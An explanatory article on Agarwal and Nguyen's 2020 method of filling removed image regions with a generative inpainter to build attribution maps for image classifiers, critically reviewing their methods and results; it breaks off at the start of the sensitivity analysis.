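# Agarwal and Nguyen's generative inpainting method for attribution maps

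## Attribution maps and the problem of removing part of an image

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each pixel of an image by how much it counted for or against an image classifier's output. Many methods make these maps by removing part of the image, running the classifier again and recording how far its score falls. Something has to fill the gap, and most methods use flat gray, random noise or a blurred copy of what was there. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) proposed using a generative inpainting model (an inpainter), a neural network that fills a hole in a photograph with believable content that fits the rest. They then measure the change in the classifier's score as before.

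Chirag Agarwal and Anh Nguyen, then at Auburn University, presented the paper at the Asian Conference on Computer Vision in November 2020. They tried generative inpainting with three existing attribution methods: Sliding-Patch (SP), Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) and Meaningful Perturbation (MP).

Such maps are useful in practice because a classifier can be right for the wrong reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Measuring its accuracy would not reveal this, but a good attribution map would show high scores on the snow.

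### From a class score to a map

A classifier takes a square color image x and gives it a score s(x), the probability of one class of interest, such as "freight car". The paper uses two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. One was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. The probabilities over all classes add up to 1, so the score for "freight car" can fall when a change to the image removes evidence of a freight car or adds evidence of something else. An attribution map A assigns every pixel a number between −1 and 1, positive where the pixel supported the class and negative where it counted against it.

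Agarwal and Nguyen regard removal as a principled way to get these numbers because it is an intervention in the causal sense, changing one thing while holding everything else fixed to see how the outcome changes. Ideally, someone would physically move the freight car out of the scene and take the same photograph again, with whatever stood behind the car now in view. This is rarely possible, and never possible with a picture found on the internet.

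Researchers also can't simply leave the pixels out. Most models need a value for every input feature, so removal has to be simulated, as Covert and Lee (2022) explain in their lecture *Removal-based explanations*. Removing part of an image is harder than removing a word from a sentence, which just leaves a shorter sentence. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the whole picture and cannot skip a hole.

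So the methods mix two images:

x̄ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + f ⊙ m

Here m is a mask the size of the image, with 1 at every pixel to remove and 0 everywhere else. The second image, f, supplies the fill, which is the pixels that replace the removed ones, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result, x̄, is a perturbation sample that matches the original image where m is 0 and f where m is 1. The attribution of the removed region is the drop in score, s(x) − s(x̄). If the score rises, the attribution is negative, which means the region had been lowering the score for the class.

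Agarwal and Nguyen use a photograph of a freight car to show what can go wrong. The ImageNet classifier gives the photograph a score of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a gray patch of 29 by 29 pixels, less than 2 percent of the image, lowers the score to 0.391, for an attribution of 0.441. Graying out the background and leaving the car in view lowers the score to 0.003, for an attribution of 0.829. Taken at face value, these attributions mean that the background mattered almost twice as much as the covered part of the car.

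That could be true, since freight cars stand on rails and a classifier may well use the rails. But subtracting the scores doesn't show whether the classifier has lost useful evidence or is responding to a strange gray picture with a freight car in it. When an inpainter filled the same masks, the drops were smaller, and the score fell substantially only once the car itself was gone. This one image was picked to illustrate the argument, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

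### What gray, noise and blur leave behind or add

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), who devised MP in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wanted to simulate natural or plausible changes to an image. They had no access to the process that generates images, so they settled for what are now the usual fills, which they called "three obvious proxies": a constant color, noise and blur.

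The constant color is usually the average over the training images, which for ImageNet is a mid-gray. Standard preprocessing maps this gray to zero, so it looks like a neutral choice. Filling a region with it removes the original content completely but adds a flat shape with hard edges. Dabkowski and Gal point out that every way of removing evidence also introduces new evidence. For example, a green fill may suggest grass and so raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

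Later measurements support this for black, which is similar to gray. Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16 patches of ImageNet images and recorded what a ResNet-50 predicted. With half of each image gone, the predictions clustered in a few unrelated classes, among them maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was classifying the mask, since these are plausible labels for a picture covered in black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, which should have had little effect.

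Noise gives each removed pixel a random value. This also destroys the content, but it produces a speckled texture and, like a constant color, sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi found that both fills create artifacts more easily than blur does. In one of their examples, the method used a constant fill and was supposed to find the important region by deleting as little as possible. It left the pole in the picture intact and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, because those marks were enough to ruin the classification.

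Blurring part of an image adds few hard edges, but it keeps the broad layout of color and shape, so a blurred beach is still recognizable. Dabkowski and Gal note that blur removes evidence poorly from images with little fine detail, such as those of a seashore or mountains.

| Fill | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant color | Nothing of the original content | A flat, hard-edged shape, and a color that may suggest a class |
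| Noise | Nothing of the original content | Speckle and sharp contrasts |
| Blur | Broad colors and shapes | A soft smear, with fewer sharp artifacts |

A better constant or a stronger blur may not solve this problem. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 fills in tests that score finished attribution maps, where the same problem arises. It measured how well each fill removed information and how far it pushed the image from those the network was trained on. No existing fill did well on both measures, and the ones that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training images. Most of the fills even produced a confident class prediction when they covered the entire image, so a patch that looks empty to a person may still affect a network's prediction.

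### The out-of-distribution hypothesis

Images like these are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the classifier learned from, so its output on them may be unreliable. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore hypothesized that maps built on such images may be unfaithful, meaning that the scores do not reflect what the classifier relies on. They also hypothesized that the maps may be sensitive to arbitrary settings, so that a different patch size or random seed changes the map.

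This drew on two earlier studies that Nguyen co-authored. In the first, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm changed images at random, kept those a network scored highest for some class, and repeated this over thousands of generations. Many of the resulting patterns were meaningless to people, yet the network assigned them to familiar classes with 99.99 percent confidence.

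Their leading explanation is that a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. Real starfish photographs can occupy just a small part of the region it assigns to "starfish", and an image deep inside that region gets a high score however odd it looks. A model that also estimated how probable an image is could flag such cases, but the generative models of the time could not do this for ImageNet-sized data.

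This is suggestive but indirect support for the hypothesis. The fooling images came from a long search for high scores, whereas a gray square involves no such search. Even searching did not always produce high scores. When the algorithm altered ImageNet-sized images pixel by pixel, the median confidence was only about 22 percent after 20,000 generations. The parallel is closest for MP, which also searches for a mask that changes the score and can therefore produce the same kind of artifact.

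The second study, *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), examined how arbitrary settings affect attribution maps, using seven attribution methods and four classifiers. Two classifiers were ordinary (GoogLeNet and ResNet-50), and two were "robust" versions of the same networks, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to pixels. The researchers varied one setting at a time on 1,735 ImageNet images that all four classified correctly, then compared the resulting maps. One of their measures was SSIM, a similarity index on which identical images score 1.

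LIME uses a random selection of perturbation samples. When the researchers changed just the random seed, its maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 had an average SSIM of only 0.555. SP slides a gray patch across the image. Changing the width of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel left its maps for the same network very similar, with an SSIM of 0.963, but the error in locating the object from those maps still varied noticeably, with a standard deviation of 0.12 around a mean of 0.46.

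This establishes that the maps are sensitive, but not that unnatural fills are the reason, and some of the sensitivity clearly has other causes. LIME samples a limited number of masks from an enormous set, so its maps would vary somewhat between seeds with any fill. The researchers tested SP on a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, and patches of 29 pixels or less produced blank maps because they hid too little of the ball. Methods that use no fill, such as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, were also sensitive.

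Jain and colleagues published better evidence on the cause two years after the paper. They retrained a ResNet on images with half the patches missing. Under masking, it kept its original predictions much more often than the standard network did, as one would expect if the standard network's predictions changed because masked images were unlike its training images. They also made LIME maps for a standard ResNet-50 with eight different fill colors. The highest-ranked regions agreed from one color to the next little more than random choices would, so the maps can hardly describe the classifier alone.

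### Averaging over what could have been there

If the trouble is that the fill looks like nothing in the training data, the natural remedy is a fill that could have been in the photograph. The idea is older than the inpainters that made it practical. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, asked what a classifier's output should be when part of its input is unknown. Their answer, building on earlier work by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, was an average:

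p(c | rest) = Σ p(v | rest) · p(c | rest, v)

Here c is the class, "rest" is the visible part of the image, and v is one possible content of the missing part. The sum runs over all possible contents. Each term is the classifier's probability for c when v fills the gap, weighted by how likely v is given the rest of the image. Gray squares contribute little to this average because photographs rarely contain them.

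Nobody can list every possible content of a patch, so Zintgraf and colleagues approximated the average by sampling:

1. Take a small patch, typically 10 by 10 pixels, and a slightly larger one around it, 14 by 14.
2. Draw ten plausible contents for the inner patch, given the ring of pixels around it. A simple statistical model, a multivariate normal distribution, supplies them.
3. Run the classifier on all ten versions and average the class probability.
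4. Compare this average with the probability for the intact image, as a difference in log-odds.
5. Repeat for every position of the patch, and give each pixel the mean over all the patches that contained it.

The procedure took an average of 20 minutes per image with AlexNet, the fastest of the three networks they tried, and 70 minutes with VGG, the slowest. They expected more sophisticated generative models to give better results but to need more computation.

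With this kind of averaging, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. If the neighboring pixels predict its content, the samples restore that content and the classifier's output barely changes. Zintgraf and colleagues counted this as a gain, since such pixels are redundant. But it can also hide what the classifier relies on. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. If part of the snow is removed, a good generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the map can miss the snow's importance.

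Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, wrote down the same average for their method FIDO-CA and drew the samples from an inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen's approach in effect estimates this average from a single sample. Their inpainter, DeepFill-v1, returns one completed image for each mask, in about 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor, and they use that image's score as the estimate. The estimate is good when the surroundings nearly determine what belongs in the gap, but if several quite different things could plausibly fill it, the attribution depends on which one the inpainter produced.

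## How an inpainter is built into three attribution methods

The content DeepFill-v1 generates for a gap depends on how its developers trained it. *Generative Image Inpainting with Contextual Attention* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the network. It takes a color image whose missing pixels are white and a binary mask that marks where they are, and it outputs a complete image of the same size. The final picture uses this output for the pixels in the hole and the original photograph for all the others.

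For training, they cut one rectangle of at most 128 by 128 pixels from a random position in a 256-by-256 photograph and had the network restore it. Part of the penalty measured how much each restored pixel differed from the original. Many things could plausibly fill the middle of a large hole, so they reduced this part by 1 percent for each pixel of distance from the visible part of the image. The rest of the penalty came from two "critic" networks that learned to tell completed images from real ones.

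DeepFill-v1 first produces a rough fill, then refines it using two parallel branches. One compares small patches of the fill with patches from the visible part of the image and rebuilds the fill from the closest matches. The other generates new content without copying.

Agarwal and Nguyen used two trained copies, one for each classifier's dataset. They add the inpainter, written G, by changing one term of the mixing formula:

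f = G(m, x), so x̄ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + G(m, x) ⊙ m

The inpainter has to run again for every perturbation sample because its fill depends on both the image and the mask, which determines the pixels it can work from. By contrast, a gray fill is the same for every image, and a blurred copy of an image can be reused for every mask on it. Agarwal and Nguyen also tried DeepFill-v2, a successor built for irregular holes, but the overall results did not change significantly.

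### Sliding-Patch and SP-G

SP, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced in 2014, slides a gray square across the image and assigns the drop in score at each position to the pixel at the square's center. Centering the square on every pixel of a 224-by-224 image would take 50,176 runs of the classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen instead moved a 29-by-29 square three pixels at a time. This gives (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions in each direction and a 66-by-66 map, which they interpolated to the size of the image.

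SP-G keeps all of this but replaces the gray square with inpainted content. One map takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 inpainter calls, or about 15 minutes at 0.2 seconds per call. This is an upper estimate because Yu and colleagues measured the 0.2 seconds on 512-by-512 images, which have four times as many pixels as the ones DeepFill-v1 fills here. Processing several samples at once would save more time.

In the freight car photograph, covering part of the car with a gray square gave an attribution of 0.441. When the inpainter filled the same square, it completed the car, and the score rose from 0.832 to 0.840, giving an attribution of −0.008.

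A low attribution may only mean that the surroundings predict the missing pixels, as with Zintgraf and colleagues' averaging. This often happens when a small square covers part of a large object, so SP-G maps still depend on the size of the square.

### LIME and LIME-G

LIME removes irregular regions, many at a time, and works out afterwards how much each one mattered. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, set out the algorithm in five steps:

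1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are small groups of adjacent, similar pixels.
2. Create perturbation samples by choosing at random which superpixels to keep and which to replace with a fill.
3. Give each sample a weight, which is higher the closer the sample is to the original image.
4. Run the classifier on every sample.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which superpixels are present, with the weights deciding how much each sample counts.

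Agarwal and Nguyen used 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, so the linear model is

s(x̄) ≈ b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a₅₀z₅₀

where zₖ is 1 if superpixel k is present and 0 if a fill has replaced it. The fitted number aₖ becomes the attribution of every pixel in superpixel k. If the score is typically 0.3 higher when the superpixel containing a wheel is present, whatever else is missing, its attribution will be about 0.3. The 1,000 samples have to stand in for 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, roughly a quadrillion.

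Agarwal and Nguyen describe the last step more loosely, saying that LIME divides each sample's score equally among the superpixels removed in that sample and then averages over the samples. Taken literally, this would give the highest attributions to superpixels whose removal leaves the score high, the opposite of what LIME does. But they ran the code that LIME's developers released, so their maps should come from the linear fit.

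LIME-G changes only the fill in step 2. It needs 1,000 inpainter calls, which take a little over three minutes at 0.2 seconds each. The freight car picture with the grayed-out background was a LIME sample, and its score of 0.003 would be strong evidence in the fit that the background matters. With the background inpainted instead, the same sample scored 0.898, which is evidence that the background doesn't matter.

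LIME's masks are harder for the inpainter than SP's. If each superpixel has a 50% chance of removal, a typical sample is missing about half the image, in scattered pieces. DeepFill-v1 accepts several holes of any shape, but it was trained only on single rectangular holes covering at most a quarter of the image. LIME-G samples can therefore contain obvious errors even when they look more natural than gray-filled ones.

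### Meaningful Perturbation and why it needed rebuilding

SP and LIME choose their masks without looking at the scores, whereas MP searches for a single mask. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the mask in the direction that most reduces a chosen quantity. In its simplest form, that quantity is

λ‖m‖₁ + s(x̄)

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values, which measures how much of the image the mask removes, and λ sets the cost of removing more. This is the deletion objective, which looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score. The fill is a blurred copy of the image. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly blurred, and the finished mask is the attribution map. (Fong and Vedaldi write their masks the other way round, with 1 for pixels to keep.)

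Fong and Vedaldi found that this simple version often produced masks that exploited quirks of the network. In one case the mask added elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. To prevent this, they extended the objective to

λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂TV(m) + E[s(Φ(x̄, τ))]

TV(m), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring mask values, so it penalizes ragged masks. Φ shifts the image by a small random number of pixels, τ, and E averages over these shifts, so a mask gains little if it works at only one exact position. Fong and Vedaldi also learned a mask of only 28 by 28 values, which they enlarged to the image's size at each of 300 steps.

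An inpainter is hard to use in this search because it requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present, and MP's mask removes some pixels only partly. Two teams tried treating every pixel above a threshold mask value as missing, but both had poor results.

Chang and colleagues tested eight thresholds on 1,000 ImageNet images. They counted an error when a box drawn around the highlighted region matched the labeled object poorly. The error rate ranged from 57.5 to 90.2 percent across the thresholds, compared with 61.3 percent for MP with blur. They also used the saliency metric, which is lower, and therefore better, when the classifier still recognizes a small crop. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 improved this score from 1.272 to 0.535. MP with blur scored 1.097, so the inpainter could help considerably, but only at some thresholds.

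The other attempt was in an early version of Agarwal and Nguyen's paper, *Removing Input Features via a Generative Model to Explain Their Attributions* (Agarwal, Schonfeld and Nguyen, 2019), which used a threshold of 0.5. The error in locating objects was 30.4 percent with the inpainter and 30.0 percent with blur. The maps also varied more between random starting masks with the inpainter than with blur. They suggested that the inpainter made little difference because MP's mask was small and heavily smoothed, and because DeepFill-v1 was not designed for holes of arbitrary shape.

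In the published paper, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the search. They argued that MP was too sensitive to its settings, and that the size and smoothness terms shaped the mask so strongly that the content of the fill had little influence. Their simplified method, MP2, drops the size term, the smoothness term, the random shifts and the fixed number of steps, and with them four hyperparameters. It proceeds as follows:

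1. Start with a 28-by-28 mask of zeros, which removes nothing.
2. Calculate how strongly the score responds to a small change in each mask value.
3. Set the two values with the strongest response to 1, and fill the corresponding parts of the image.
4. Repeat until the score falls to the level of a random guess, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.003 for Places365.

MP2-G replaces MP2's blur with the inpainter. Every mask value is 0 or 1, so MP2-G needs no threshold. The search sets two of the mask's 784 values per step, so it takes at most 392 steps, or under 80 seconds with one inpainter call per step.

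MP2's simpler search never restores a part of the image once it has removed it, so the final region may not be the smallest one that works. It also borrows its rule of adding two pixels at a time from JSMA, an adversarial attack that looks for small changes that make a classifier fail, but omits the smoothness term and random shifts that Fong and Vedaldi added to prevent adversarial effects. The coarse mask offers some protection because each of its values controls an 8-by-8 block of the image, which rules out fine patterns.

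### Why blur cannot reach the stopping level

MP2's stopping rule works poorly with blur. Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred all 2,000 of their test images, and the average score for the correct class was still 0.32, hundreds of times the stopping level. The nine examples they printed scored between 0.015 and 0.929. When a fully blurred image still scores above the stopping level, the search can keep adding pixels until the mask covers the whole image, and the resulting map doesn't show which parts mattered. Even in the freight car photograph, where blur brought the score down to 0.001, MP2 had to blur the whole picture, while MP2-G reached the same score by replacing the car.

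The original MP had a related problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that its masks altered an average of 99 percent of the pixels in a set of ImageNet photographs whose labeled objects covered only about 20 percent of the image. With an inpainter and a threshold, the masks altered 40 percent.

Fong and Vedaldi measured how well a mask suppressed the score relative to the score of the fully blurred image, so a mask could count as completely effective without bringing the score near zero. MP2 does not adjust for the limits of blur in this way. Comparing MP2 with MP2-G therefore simultaneously tests whether realistic fills give better maps and whether the fill can satisfy this stopping rule.

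### Deletion or preservation

FIDO-CA, which Chang and colleagues published earlier, uses the same DeepFill-v1 inpainter but avoids the threshold in another way. It learns a probability for each pixel, draws batches of random binary masks from these probabilities, inpaints the holes and adjusts the probabilities according to the scores. One map takes about a minute on a GPU.

It also pursues the opposite goal. With m equal to 1 for removed pixels, the two objectives are to minimize:

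- **Deletion:** λ‖m‖₁ + s(x̄)
- **Preservation:** λ‖1 − m‖₁ − s(x̄)

The preservation objective is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when the fill replaces everything else. Chang and colleagues tried both deletion and preservation and saw more artifacts in the deletion maps, especially with a plain average-color fill. They suspected that deletion is too easy. To lower the score for "goose", a mask only has to raise the score of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, and adversarial examples exploit the same freedom. Raising the score of one particular class by accident is much harder. They also thought background texture might be easier for the inpainter to generate.

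Agarwal and Nguyen took the opposite view, arguing that preservation requires the inpainter to generate an entire background from little more than the object, which DeepFill-v1 never learned to do. To check this, they chose 50 ImageNet bird photographs at random and used a separate network to outline each bird. DeepFill-v1 produced realistic pictures of the scene when it filled in the bird, but when it filled in everything else, it produced unrealistic backgrounds with feathers and beaks pasted into them.

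This result was judged by eye on one kind of subject, but it is unsurprising given the design of DeepFill-v1. The network builds its fill partly from patches of the visible image, so when only a bird is visible, it can copy only parts of the bird. The holes are also far larger than those it was trained on. If an object takes up 20 percent of a photograph, deletion leaves a hole within the range that Yu and colleagues used in training, while preservation leaves one more than three times the size of the largest hole they used.

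Yu and colleagues trained the inpainter to restore whatever a random rectangle had covered, which could be part of an object. Agarwal and Nguyen slightly overstate its training objective when they describe it as replacing an object with background. This training is why the inpainter completed the freight car under SP-G's square. It reliably removes an object only when the mask hides nearly all of the object.

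The two teams worried about different failures, and both could be right. The inpainter does badly at the task preservation requires, so the samples are again unlike the training images. Deletion is more manageable for the inpainter, but it gives the search more ways to lower the score without removing the evidence. The bird test measures only the quality of the fills, so it doesn't show whether MP2-G avoids the artifacts that Chang and colleagues saw.

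### Whether this was the first success with an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen say that their results are the first to show that an inpainter improves this kind of attribution method. They acknowledge FIDO-CA but point out that it did worse than most methods that use no inpainter. Chang and colleagues' own results, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, support this for locating objects but not for the saliency metric. Lower is better in both columns:

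| Method | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO with average color | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO with blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO with random colors | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO with a simpler inpainter (VAE) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO-CA (DeepFill-v1) | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's method | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses no fill | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| A fixed box in the center of the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |

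FIDO-CA located objects worse than a fixed box in the center, yet it had the best saliency-metric score of any method tested. Chang and colleagues had not expected it to locate objects well, because it highlights the few pixels that preserve the classifier's score, while human labelers draw a box around the entire object.

The VAE row is harder to reconcile with the claim. A VAE (variational autoencoder) is another kind of generative model, and Chang and colleagues used one built to complete images. With the rest of the method unchanged, it beat average color, blur and random colors on both measures, although it led random colors by only 0.6 percentage points in locating objects.

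Another precedent comes from medical imaging. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes 2019 work by Hristina Uzunova and colleagues that used a VAE as the fill in MP. The VAE turned a retinal scan into its closest healthy equivalent, so deleting a region meant replacing diseased tissue with healthy tissue. This gave better explanations than a constant color or blur, though none of the methods tested was satisfactory. The VAE reconstructed the whole scan instead of filling a hole from its surroundings, so it wasn't strictly an inpainter. But Agarwal and Nguyen also claim more broadly to be the first to show that generative models improve the accuracy and reliability of explanations, and this result at least weakens the part about accuracy.

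In the 2019 version of their paper, Agarwal and Nguyen cited both precedents and described their contribution more narrowly. Both earlier teams had worked only within the MP framework, and neither had tested whether a generative fill makes maps less sensitive to arbitrary settings. Agarwal and Nguyen's stronger claim to novelty is that they made the same substitution in three methods and measured its effect on that sensitivity.

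## What the 2020 experiments found

Agarwal and Nguyen claimed that inpainting removes the evidence for a class more effectively than other fills, and that it makes attribution maps more accurate and less sensitive to arbitrary settings. Their main tests used 2,000 randomly chosen validation images from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, all classified correctly by the matching ResNet-50. The results therefore don't cover maps of a classifier's mistakes, which are often what someone debugging a classifier most wants to see.

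### Cutting out birds

Agarwal and Nguyen tested object removal without using attribution maps. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation network and filled the outlined area in four ways. They then counted how many of the filled pictures Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, still labeled correctly.

Agarwal and Nguyen also measured how much each picture differed from the original, using MS-SSIM and LPIPS. MS-SSIM is the similarity index SSIM calculated at several scales. LPIPS compares how a neural network represents the two images and is 0 when the images are identical.

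| Fill | Still classified correctly | MS-SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 | 2.423 |
| Gray | 13.3% | 0.731 | 3.186 |
| Inpainting | 8.9% | 0.707 | 3.208 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 | 3.639 |

In their list of findings, Agarwal and Nguyen write that photographs with the object blurred or grayed out are "3 times more recognizable" than inpainted ones. This figure is correct for blur, but the ratio for gray is only 1.5. Replacing the object with noise did better than inpainting on all three measures, and left half as many birds recognizable as inpainting did.

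These numbers can't show that the inpainter is the better fill, because the classifier may have failed on noise either because noise removed the bird more thoroughly or because the speckled patch disrupted the classifier, which is the problem inpainting is supposed to solve. The similarity measures have the same weakness, since a fill that ruined the image would score well on both. The argument for the inpainter is that it scored close to noise while producing a believable photograph, though Agarwal and Nguyen judged believability by eye.

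The classifier still correctly identified 89 of the 1,000 inpainted birds, whereas random guessing among ImageNet's classes would get about one right. Parts of a bird may have remained outside the outline, or the inpainter may have partly redrawn it. The classifier may also have recognized some birds by their habitat, even though the inpainting had successfully removed them.

### Three measures of accuracy

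No dataset records which pixels a classifier relied on, so researchers score attribution maps with indirect metrics. Agarwal and Nguyen used three, and lower scores are better on all of them.

Localization error measures how often a map fails to locate the labeled object. Agarwal and Nguyen kept the pixels whose attribution was above some fraction of the map's maximum, drew a box around them and compared it with the box a person had drawn. The map succeeded if the two boxes' shared area was at least half of the total area they covered. For each method, they chose the fraction that worked best on a separate set of 1,000 images.

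The deletion metric tests whether the pixels that a map scores highest matter to the classifier. It sets pixels to gray in order from highest score to lowest, 1,792 at a time, and records the class score after each of the 28 steps needed to cover a 224-by-224 image. The metric is the area under the curve of these class scores. A good map should make the class score drop sharply in the early steps, which gives a small area. The test uses gray, one of the fills that the paper criticizes.

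The saliency metric rewards a small crop that the classifier still recognizes. It takes the smallest rectangle around the high-scoring pixels, enlarges it to full size and calculates

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(s(crop))

where a is the fraction of the image that the crop covers and s(crop) is its class score. A crop of 40 percent of the image with a score of 0.8 gets −0.69, while the whole image with the same score gets 0.22. The floor of 0.05 means that crops smaller than 5 percent earn no extra credit.

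Agarwal and Nguyen ran eight methods. The baseline is a box around the whole image for localization and a random map for the other metrics:

| Method | Localization error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Saliency, ImageNet | Saliency, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.7% | 0.2083 | 0.2151 | 0.3294 | 1.117 |
| SP | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 | 0.3774 | 1.1311 |
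| SP-G | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 | 0.3122 | 1.1148 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 | 0.1191 | 0.9597 |
| LIME-G | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 | 0.1159 | 0.9568 |
| MP | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 | 0.1182 | 1.0413 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 | 0.0890 | 0.9331 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 | 0.0540 | 0.9156 |
| FIDO-CA | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 | 0.1071 | 0.9263 |

Each G-method beat its counterpart in every column, a total of 15 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since several use the same images and maps, but such a consistent result would be unlikely if the fill made no difference.

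The gains varied a lot. LIME-G clearly outperformed LIME in the deletion metric but only barely in the saliency metric. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that the two methods often pick the same superpixels and so produce very similar crops.

SP-G improved on SP in every column, but SP had done worse than the baseline on everything except the ImageNet deletion metric, so its maps were often less useful than no map at all. It is unclear whether SP-G beats the baseline for localization, because the paper gives two figures for the whole-image error. SP-G's error of 38.95 percent narrowly beats the 39.7 percent in the table but not the 38.56 percent in the caption.

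The table's figure of 39.7 percent is probably right. Each image in a set of 2,000 counts for 0.05 percentage points, so the caption's 38.56 percent is not a possible result. It may be left over from the 2019 version of the paper, for which Agarwal and Nguyen used a different set of images. Even with the table's figure, SP-G's advantage over a box drawn without the classifier is 15 images in 2,000. That box does well because it succeeds whenever the object's own box fills at least half of the photograph.

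The localization metric may also undervalue SP-G. *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, the supplement to Agarwal and Nguyen's paper, shows the ten images on which SP-G scored furthest below SP. In these, SP-G had highlighted a distinctive feature of the object instead of the whole object. Such a map may describe the classifier correctly and still fail a test based on the object's outline.

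The deletion results also contain a discrepancy. According to the text, MP2-G outperformed all the other methods, but in the table LIME-G has the best score on both datasets, with 0.1171 against MP2-G's 0.1311 on ImageNet and 0.1582 against 0.1871 on Places365. On Places365, MP2-G is only slightly ahead of ordinary LIME with gray superpixels.

Agarwal and Nguyen report no significance tests for these results. With 2,000 images, each localization figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. Comparing methods on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them, but the size of the reduction depends on how often the methods disagreed, which the paper doesn't report. SP-G's gain of 59 images is probably real, while LIME-G's gain of 30 is less certain.

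The deletion results also changed between versions of the paper. In 2019, Agarwal and Nguyen found no significant difference between the G-methods and the originals on this metric. LIME-G scored slightly worse than LIME on both datasets, at 0.127 against 0.109 and 0.137 against 0.112. In the published table, LIME-G leads by a similar margin. The filtered images in the earlier version may explain part of the reversal, but the reversal suggests that the size and direction of the difference depend on the setup.

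### How much of MP2-G's gain comes from the inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen also tested MP2, which has the new search but still uses blur, so it's possible to separate the effect of the search from that of the inpainter:

| Metric | Gain from MP to MP2 | Gain from MP2 to MP2-G | Inpainter's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization, ImageNet | 4.95 points | 0.37 points | 7% |
| Deletion, ImageNet | 0.0124 | 0.0219 | 64% |
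| Deletion, Places365 | 0.0034 | 0.0109 | 76% |
| Saliency, ImageNet | 0.0292 | 0.0350 | 55% |
| Saliency, Places365 | 0.1082 | 0.0175 | 14% |

For localization, the new search corrected about 99 of 2,000 images, and the inpainter corrected about seven more. (The exact number is unclear because 24.03 percent of 2,000 is not a whole number.) A difference of seven would be statistically significant only if the two methods disagreed on about ten images in total, which is hardly plausible when they use different fills. MP2-G's lead in locating objects, which the paper presents as one of its main results, therefore comes almost entirely from the new search.

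The inpainter contributed more on the other metrics. It accounted for most of the improvement in deletion on both datasets and slightly more than half of the improvement in saliency on ImageNet. On Places365, the new search again produced most of the improvement in saliency.

MP2 located objects surprisingly well, given that with blur its mask can spread over the whole image. A mask like that would give the same box as the baseline, with an error near 40 percent. The maps presumably contain more than the final mask, such as the order in which the search added pixels. The deletion metric and the choice of a threshold both need graded values, but Agarwal and Nguyen don't explain how they got them from a mask of zeros and ones.

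MP2-G beat FIDO-CA in every column, but MP2 with blur also did so in every column except saliency on Places365, so much of MP2-G's lead has nothing to do with how an inpainter handles deletion and preservation. Agarwal and Nguyen take the lead as confirmation that deletion suits an inpainter better. The methods also differ in how they search and in mask size, which Agarwal and Nguyen give as 56 by 56 for FIDO-CA and 28 by 28 for MP2-G. A fairer test would have run MP2-G with both objectives and changed nothing else.

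FIDO-CA's localization error is also much lower here (27.9 percent) than in its developers' own tests (57.0 percent). MP's error is about half of what they reported too, so the difference probably comes from the images and the procedure. The paper's use of only correctly classified images would be one reason. The rankings within each study are more informative than the error rates.

### Sensitivity to arbitrary settings

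To measure robustness, Agarwal and Nguyen made several maps of the same image, changed one setting between them and calculated how similar the maps were. They did this for 1,000 images from each dataset:

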